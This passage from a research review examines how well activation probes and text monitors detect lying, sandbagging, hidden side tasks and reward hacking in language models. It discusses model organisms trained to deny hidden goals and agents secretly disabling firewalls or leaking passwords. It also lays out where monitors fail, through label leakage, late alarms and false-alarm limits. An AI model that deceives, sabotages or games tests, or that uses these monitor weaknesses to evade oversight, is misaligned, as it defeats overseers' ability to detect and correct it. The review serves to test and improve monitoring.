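| Fails maths questions asked in English | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The medians are 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91. The linear probes do almost as well as the axial probe, so the axial probe's size does not explain the result. The last column uses no probe, only the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully. The information is therefore available inside the model, but for these lies a probe extracts it no better than asking the model does. With the threshold set to allow 2% false alarms, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, so it isn't reliable enough to use alone.

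### Lying or recognising the goal

In the comparisons within one model, every lie concerns a goal that the researchers trained into the model, and every honest denial concerns a goal that they didn't. A probe that detected only whether the model was familiar with the goal could therefore produce the same scores.

The closest thing to a control for this is the model that promotes the fictional cloud company Bird Labs. Its system prompt states whether the user is an enterprise or a free customer. The researchers trained it to recommend Bird Labs to enterprise customers and deny doing so, and to behave as the original model would with free customers. The two conditions use the same weights and differ in one line of the prompt.

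| Customer | Recommends Bird Labs on questions about GPUs (AI chips) | Denial of the goal | AUROC against other denials | Denials flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 158 of 159 | A lie | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free | 0 of 159 | True | 0.745 | 2% |

If the probe detected only that the weights had been trained on this topic, the two AUROCs should be about equal, so the drop from 0.997 to 0.745 is good evidence against that explanation. But a pure lie detector should score about 0.5 for free customers, because their denials are as honest as the denials of other goals. Something else about the questions or the model's training on them must account for the 0.245 above that level.

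The control also doesn't show whether the probe detects the model's lie or its active goal, because with enterprise customers the model has an active goal and lies about it. The same organism could help separate the two, because it confesses when an enterprise customer gives a password, as it did in 99 of 100 trials. A lie detector should treat the confession as honest, while a detector of active goals would still flag it. *Telling FIBS* uses the password only to check that the training worked. The test wouldn't be perfect, since a confession and a denial use different words, but the contrast between "Yes." and "No." would remove some of that difference.

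The maths model raises another problem. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked each model a question that brings out its hidden behaviour, then asked about the goal with the model's answer still in the conversation. AUROC rose for all eight models, and for the maths model it rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They conclude that without such an example the maths model may not have believed it had the goal.

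However, this experiment no longer keeps the words the same. In the conversations that end in a lie, an earlier turn shows the model getting a maths question wrong, while in those that end in an honest denial, it shows the model answering a question from another topic. A careful reader could use that difference to tell the lies from the denials, so the 0.93 is not evidence of introspection. The reasoning also risks being circular, because if a missed lie counts as a sign that the model lacked the belief, no result can count against the probe. Before the probe missed these lies, the evidence for the belief looked strong. *Did you lie?*, the paper the model comes from, reports that its maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

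### Asking ten times

Another test in *Telling FIBS* established the model's belief by asking it each MMLU question ten times and keeping only the questions it answered the same way every time. The researchers then added a claim to the prompt that the answer key marked a particular option as correct. In one case, Qwen3.5-397B answered C all ten times to a question about the Palaeolithic. When the prompt said that the key marked D, the model argued for D without mentioning the key.

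The researchers ask the model whether its answer would have been the same without the key, then fill in the reply "Yes." themselves. That reply is a lie if the model abandoned its belief and true if the key agreed with that belief. The model's reasoning has to be removed because, in the model families where the researchers tried keeping it, it mentioned the key in 98–100% of the deceptive cases and only 60–74% of the honest ones. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe still scored close to 1.0 on the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, and so did the models' own yes/no probabilities.

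This is Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison of motivated and aligned answers with a firmer label, since ten agreeing answers are better evidence of a belief than one, but it has the same leak. If 90% of the firm beliefs are correct, at most 10% of the answers that abandon them can be correct, and a probe that detected only correctness would score at least 0.90. The label is introspective in that researchers need the extra runs to establish it, but a reader who knows about the Palaeolithic could often guess it.

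To separate the two explanations, a test would need cases where the model firmly believes a wrong answer and the key points to the right one. A model that follows the key in these cases states something true that it believes is false, which the paper's definition counts as a knowing falsehood. A detector of correctness would rank these lies as more honest than the sincere answers, so its AUROC on these cases would fall to 0.

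### Why an earlier probe did worse

Seven of the eight organisms come from *Did you lie?*, where the follow-up probe did worse on lies trained into the models than on lies requested by a prompt. Its median AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.75, and its balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.65.

A failure like this is informative only if the models were lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might believe it, or might produce the sentence by reflex, without any belief about the sky's colour. The researchers surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They therefore tested their own models on new questions that depend on the belief but don't ask about it directly, such as the translations into French mentioned earlier. The models that secretly assume the user's gender acted on that assumption in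 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. *Did you lie?* acknowledges that any such check is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it said is already a form of lie detection. The method can therefore only produce lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting.

When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the hidden assumption about gender, the follow-up probe's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93, so the content of the lies does not seem to explain the probe's failure. How the model acquired the behaviour did seem to matter for this probe, unlike for the instruction-pair probe.

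*Telling FIBS* reports a median AUROC of 0.94 on the same seven organisms, against 0.75 for the follow-up probe:

| Probe | Four assorted traits | Assumed gender | Failing maths | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Did you lie?*, follow-up | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| *Telling FIBS*, linear probe on one layer | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| *Telling FIBS*, axial | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

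**The 0.94 comes from transcripts that still contain the reasoning.** The researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning shows the hidden goal, so the axial probe could be reading a written statement of it. This comparison is therefore not a matched-output test. The earlier results without the reasoning are less open to this problem. Their median for these seven organisms is 0.90, still well above 0.75, though the two studies used different honest answers for comparison.

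Part of the improvement comes from the probe's design. A linear probe on the best single layer has a median of 0.86, so about 0.08 comes from the axial probe's larger size and wider view. The remaining gap of about 0.11 could come from the training data, the questions or the reading position. The researchers picked the best layer using the test results, so the true gap may be smaller. The follow-up probe also trained on a much narrower task, in which a model lies about which country a city is in.

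### Text by another author

Researchers can also keep the label the same but use text from a different author. Text is on-policy if the model under study wrote it in response to the prompt shown, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or a different prompt. Off-policy lies are easy to collect and to run through a model by teacher forcing, but the model may not have been inclined to tell them. Anthropic has described this mismatch as one possible reason why lie detectors generalise badly, because training on off-policy lies may teach them the wrong features.

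The results on the trained organisms don't fit a simple version of that hypothesis. The follow-up probe in *Did you lie?* was trained on answers that each model had written itself, and the instruction-pair probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* was trained on statements written by somebody else, yet both fell to a median AUROC of 0.75. The probes in *Telling FIBS* did better than either, although their training data included no transcripts written by the organisms.

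How well this off-policy training transfers depends on the behaviour and the model. It worked for most denials of hidden goals, less well for assumptions about gender, and poorly for deliberate failure at maths. It also worked for answers that follow an answer key, except in the smallest models. On politically sensitive questions about China, every probe reached at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, this last test does not use matched outputs. A judge labelled the replies by reading them, and the test used only those rated almost entirely truthful or extremely deceptive, so anyone who knows the history can tell the two groups apart from the text alone.

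A probe can also use authorship as a shortcut during training. In the follow-up part of the FIBS data, a model with no added instruction writes the honest answers that follow an honest reply, while another model writes the falsehoods, typically under a hidden instruction that the researchers then delete. The falsehoods may therefore fit the visible conversation less naturally, and a probe could learn to detect unexpected text instead of lies. The researchers reduce this risk by including honest corrections written under hidden instructions and by using fixed answers under both labels.

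Surprise could still help at test time, because the model did not write the filled-in "Yes." and "No." either. A model that has just lied may give "Yes." a lower probability as an answer to "Did you respond truthfully?". A probe that measured only how unexpected each answer was would reproduce the model's own yes/no probabilities, and the axial probe does have almost the same median as those probabilities across the eight organisms. But it is 0.06 better on the model that flatters researchers and 0.16 worse on the one that assumes the user is a woman, so it is probably not measuring surprise alone.

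None of these comparisons isolates the effect of authorship, because the probes also differ in design, topic and amount of training data. A cleaner experiment would train two probes of the same design on answers to the same questions, one using answers the model wrote and the other using answers another model wrote. It would then test both probes on lies the model tells without being asked to lie.

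## What a monitor's score entitles its users to claim

Whether outcome leakage matters depends on what someone claims on the strength of a score. People use monitors' scores to support four claims, in rising order of the evidence they need:

| Claim | Reading position | Source of the label | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognition:** the probe detects behaviour that has occurred | Any token from the onset on | A judge's reading of the output | New tasks, with the false-alarm rate on harmless ones |
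| **Advantage:** it does so better or more cheaply than a reader of the text | Any token from the onset on | A judge's reading of the output | A text monitor with the same text and comparable training, and the cost of both |
| **Warning:** it fires before the behaviour | Before a named event, such as the harmful command | The outcome and the time of the event | Lead times, false alarms on harmless runs, and a text baseline that stops at the same token |
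| **Hidden disposition:** it detects a tendency that the text does not show | Before the onset, or where the visible output is the same in both classes | Repeated runs, or a cause established independently | A text baseline that fails on the same examples |

A probe that only has to recognise behaviour can do so by reading the trace, but a score obtained this way does not show that the probe has detected a hidden disposition. A probe that reads the trace can still have an advantage over a text monitor if it gets more information from the trace, or the same information for less money.

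### Probes against text monitors for agents

*Telling FIBS* compares probes with text monitors on AI agents working through SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated tasks. Every agent had an ordinary task from a user. In half of the SHADE-Arena runs and four fifths of the BashArena runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task, such as disabling a firewall or leaking passwords.

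After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in "Yes." and "No." as answers and used the contrast between the two scores, as they did for denials of hidden goals. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the steps, and the first one it marked as work on the side task is the onset. The onset and all later steps count as positives, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs count as negatives.

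This design suits recognising an act that has already happened, because the probe reads after the act. In the example run that the paper plots, the probe's score crosses the alarm threshold at the onset of the behaviour. The agent had its instructions from the start, so a probe that detected plans should have crossed the threshold earlier.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The best text monitors, language models that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. Margins this small show only that the two kinds of monitor rank steps about equally well. On BashArena, the researchers used a more pointed question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" For Qwen3.5-397B, the agent for which the best probe scored 0.980, that wording raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 over the SHADE-Arena question, which is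 more than the best probe's 0.004 margin over the text monitor.

AUROC also averages over all alarm thresholds, whereas a working monitor uses a single, usually strict threshold. The next table compares the best type of probe to Haiku, used as a text monitor, on the same BashArena steps. Each threshold allows false alarms on at most 1% of negative steps.

| Agent | AUROC, probe | AUROC, Haiku | Positive steps caught, probe | Positive steps caught, Haiku |
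|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

For the Qwen agent, the probe leads Haiku by 0.004 in AUROC but catches twice as many steps, which is a much better argument for the probe. However, Haiku was not always the strongest alternative. Kimi K3 caught 76% of the positive steps when it monitored its own runs as text.

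Part of the gap comes from how text monitors produce their scores. They give a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers count a refusal as the highest suspicion. On BashArena, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the maximum score, or its provider blocked the request, on 4.6 to 11.9% of negative steps, so no threshold could keep its false alarms to 1%. On SHADE-Arena, with false alarms limited to 5%, whether the best probe or a text monitor caught more positive steps depended on the agent. For Qwen, the best probe caught 93.6% and Sol 77.0%, while for Nemotron-3 Ultra, the best probe caught 78.9% and Haiku 88.9%.

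These figures are all shares of steps, not runs. A side-task run by the Qwen agent on BashArena has about 38 positive steps on average. A single alarm may be enough to stop the run, so a monitor that misses 65% of these steps could still catch most runs.

The comparison also can't show that the activations hold evidence missing from the text, because Haiku assigned the labels by reading each step alongside a description of the side task. A text monitor given the same description would agree with the labels almost automatically. When the researchers repeated the identical request on samples of steps, Haiku kept 95 to 97% of its labels. The text monitors that the probe beat had to work out what to look for and, unlike the probe, had no training on labelled examples. A trained text classifier would be a closer match to the probe.

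The text monitors also had no access to the system prompt that assigned the side task. If that prompt was still in the context when the researchers collected activations, the probe had information that the text monitors lacked. This could have raised the probe's score but can't explain all of it, because a probe that detected only the instruction would also fire on steps before the onset, which count as negatives.

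### Cost, and what a probe adds

According to *Telling FIBS*, which gives no prices, the text monitors cost orders of magnitude more than the probes. To save money, the researchers ran the text monitors on only every fourth BashArena step, plus the last, while the probes scored every step. The type of probe that did best on BashArena has about 3 million parameters, while the agent has 397 billion. The agent's model also has to process the inserted question and both answers at each step, but this is much less text than the transcript a separate monitor must read from the beginning.

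A text monitor can be cheap too. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter text classifier on a laptop in 15 hours. It predicts whether an agent cheated on a command-line task from the record of the agent's run. They estimate that one judgement by GPT-5.4 costs about a cent and that their classifier is 1,000 to 100,000 times cheaper. On the same 442 runs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.965 and GPT-5.4's was 0.951.

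The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of a language model that rewrote the cheating agents' messages. Those agents had received a prompt telling them to cheat, and the rewriting removed references to it. The data set's description mentions no such rewriting for the honest runs. Even so, a probe that is cheaper to run than a frontier model must also be compared with a small text classifier before its users can claim that it costs less than monitoring text.

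A company that already runs a text monitor has to decide whether to add a probe. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, score probes by what they add to a text monitor. Ranking the probe against the text monitor would not settle the decision, because the benefit of adding a monitor depends on whether it catches cases the other misses, so a weaker one can be valuable and a stronger one can be redundant.

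Belenky and colleagues' results illustrate the trade-off in adding a second detector, although both of their detectors read text. Their main classifier caught 143 of 167 cheating runs. A second one, which did not see the agents' written reasoning, caught 74. Together they caught 150, so the second added seven catches and 43 false alarms. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each false alarm, catching those seven runs takes about seven extra hours of review.

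### Lead time

The value of a warning depends on when it comes. If a harmful action happens at step $t_{\text{act}}$ and the monitor first reaches its alarm threshold at step $t_{\text{alarm}}$, then

$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{act}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

*PrefixGuard* (2026) also uses the first crossing of a threshold, and distinguishes how much warning a monitor gives from how far ahead it predicts. A monitor that estimates the risk of failure within the next three steps may raise the alarm only one step before the failure.

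Suppose an agent completes 100 harmful and 100 harmless runs of ten steps each, and the harmful action always comes at step 6. Two monitors score every step either 0.1 or 0.9. In harmful runs, the early monitor switches to 0.9 at step 3 and the late monitor at step 7, and both stay there. In harmless runs, both stay at 0.1.

| | Early monitor | Late monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC over whole runs, using the highest step score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
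| Lead time | 3 steps | −1 step |
| AUROC over steps, with positives from step 6 on | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Positive steps caught with at most 1% false alarms | 0% | 80% |

Both monitors score perfectly over whole runs, but only the early one could have prevented any harm. Scoring each step separately, as *Telling FIBS* does, still gives them the same AUROC, 0.90. Each harmful run has five positive steps, and together with one harmless run it has 15 negative steps. The early monitor gives all five positives 0.9, but it also gives 0.9 to steps 3, 4 and 5, which are negatives. Each positive therefore scores higher than 12 negatives and ties with three, for an AUROC of 13.5/15, or 0.90. The late monitor misses step 6 but catches the other four positives, which also gives 0.90.

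The useful monitor looks worthless under a strict false-alarm limit because its three steps of warning count as false alarms on 20% of the negative steps. It could meet a 1% limit only by never raising an alarm. Counting this way is reasonable for recognition, where an alarm before anything has happened is a mistake. For warning, it would be better to report the share of harmful runs in which the alarm came in time and the share of harmless runs that set off any alarm. The second figure is needed because a monitor that always fires at step 1 would score best on the first alone.

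Labelling every step of a failed run as bad causes the opposite problem. As *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) points out, a failed run may begin with valid steps that also occur in successful runs. The paper instead bases its labels on the first critical error that the agent never corrects.

Users also have to say which event the warning precedes, because "before the action" can mean several things. The detectors in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) judge an action after the agent has proposed it and before the software executes it. By then the trace is complete, but there is still time to block the action. A monitor can therefore give a useful warning of harm even if it reads only the text of the harmful command.

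Earlier warnings of failure may be hard to get. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's stated confidence and token probabilities predict failure on long research tasks. Stated confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85, but no signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through or reached 0.70 at 90% of the way. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence often concerned a path they later dropped. These signals are not probes, but the result shows that a score on finished runs is little evidence of how well a signal predicts failure halfway through.

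### What "early" means in reward-hacking monitors

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) report that signals of reward hacking often emerge early. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. Their monitor is a set of logistic regressions on features of the activations, trained to identify which version produced a token. It averages its scores over the whole chain of thought, or the whole answer if there is none, and gives one verdict per response.

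"Early" here means early in the chain of thought, which Wilhelm and colleagues divided into blocks of 64 tokens. In Llama the score started high and fell, in Qwen it rose towards the end, and in Falcon the pattern depended on the training data. They did not mark where in each response the hack began, so the lead time is unknown. A high score in the first block could precede the hack, or it could come from a plan that the model had already written down.

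Another, simpler explanation is that the probe distinguishes the versions of the model. Two versions have different weights and can give different activations for the same text, so a probe trained to tell them apart can succeed from the first token, whether or not a hack follows. This is useful information about the model, as the monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data, including for mixtures that it had not trained on. But the average score does not identify which of the model's responses will contain a hack. Testing whether the monitor can do so would require comparing responses from a single version, some with a hack and some without, at a fixed distance before the hack begins.

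Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, did mark where the hacking began. They trained a monitor on GPT-OSS-20B as the model read synthetic examples of hacking and honest work, then applied it to a later version of the model that had learned to hack programming tests through reinforcement learning. On 553 responses, the monitor separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. This is strong evidence that the monitor can recognise hacking in text the model wrote itself. However, the test left out passages that merely consider a hack, which are probably the hardest to classify.

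Ustaomeroglu and Qu then lined up the hacked responses at the first token labelled as hacking. On average, the activations shifted towards patterns associated with hacking before that token. The shift may still come from the trace, because the model can write unlabelled passages considering a hack just before it commits to one. The average also covers only responses that ended in a hack. If responses that consider an exploit and reject it show the same shift, an alarm based on it would often be false. They measured the shift with a version of the method trained without behaviour labels, and they did not evaluate that version as a monitor.

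Their steering experiment is better evidence of a usable warning. The system adjusted the model's activations only at tokens where the monitor's score exceeded 0.5. On 64 problems, detected hacks fell from 24 to none, and all 12 honest solutions that had passed the tests survived, although more responses ended without an answer. The score must therefore have risen early enough to prevent a finished exploit, though possibly only after the model had written down its plan.

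Labels based only on the final answer can make a monitor's valid warning count as a false alarm. In one case, the model had committed to an exploit in its reasoning but stopped before writing any code, so its response was labelled honest.

An early signal can also come from plain text. Belenky and colleagues deleted one action at a time from each run and measured how much their classifier's score changed. In cheating runs, 54% of the total change came from actions in the first fifth of the run, compared with 20% if the change had been spread evenly. Agents typically inspected the tests first and exploited them later. Telltale commands included searches for files with "check" or "verify" in their names.

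Deleting the most influential action from each run also lowered GPT-5.4's AUROC, from 0.951 to 0.939, while deleting a random one lowered it to 0.943. This small difference suggests that both detectors use some of the same evidence. The classifier read the complete run each time, so the 54% figure does not mean that it could have flagged the run after seeing a fifth of it. The figure does show why a probe that fires early needs a text baseline that stops at the same token. If the agent has already opened the test file, a search for the file's name might give an equally early warning.

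### Training steps and tokens

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found warning signs at earlier training steps than sustained hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with flawed tests and looked for signs that the model could judge whether a solution was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and reason about how to exploit the difference. Activation signals for these three abilities appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96, and sustained hacking began at about step 164.

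A lead of 68 training steps is measured in updates to the weights, not tokens in a response, so it doesn't show whether an alarm would sound before the model writes its next exploit. The probe could not show this anyway, because it reads at the end of a question about a finished solution that the researchers supplied, and some of those solutions are already hacks. The text of a hack can therefore explain the score, though the words of the model's assessment can't, because the probe reads before the model gives it.

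Even as a forecast about training, the activation result is retrospective. Beigi and colleagues computed the probe's directions from activations at step 200, when hacking was common, and then applied them to earlier versions of the model, so a developer at step 22 would not have had those directions. "Sustained" is also a strict threshold, since it means that at least 25% of solutions were hacks at two consecutive checks. In the paper's illustration, the model submits an exploit at step 40, before the signal for exploit reasoning appears at step 96.

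The more useful forecast in the paper uses the model's written answers rather than its activations. The researchers asked the model about fixed examples of hacks, and two language models scored its answers. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores hacked 37% of the time twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. Developers can use these scores as a warning about a model in training.

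### Testing for a disposition that the text does not show

The agent results and the reward-hacking monitors do not settle the claim of a hidden disposition. The closest evidence for it comes from two models that gave identical denials, one false and one true, so the visible text could not distinguish them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's hacking model would allow a similar test within one model. Researchers could cut each response just before its reasoning first mentions the tests, then run the model repeatedly from that point to measure how often it hacks, as Jia and colleagues did for planted instructions. They could then test how well a probe and a text classifier, each limited to what precedes the cut, predict those rates.

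The test should compare different beginnings of answers to the same problem, so that the probe can't improve its score by detecting difficulty. If the probe ranks the beginnings correctly and a well-trained text classifier cannot, the activations contain information about the outcome that this classifier does not get from the text.
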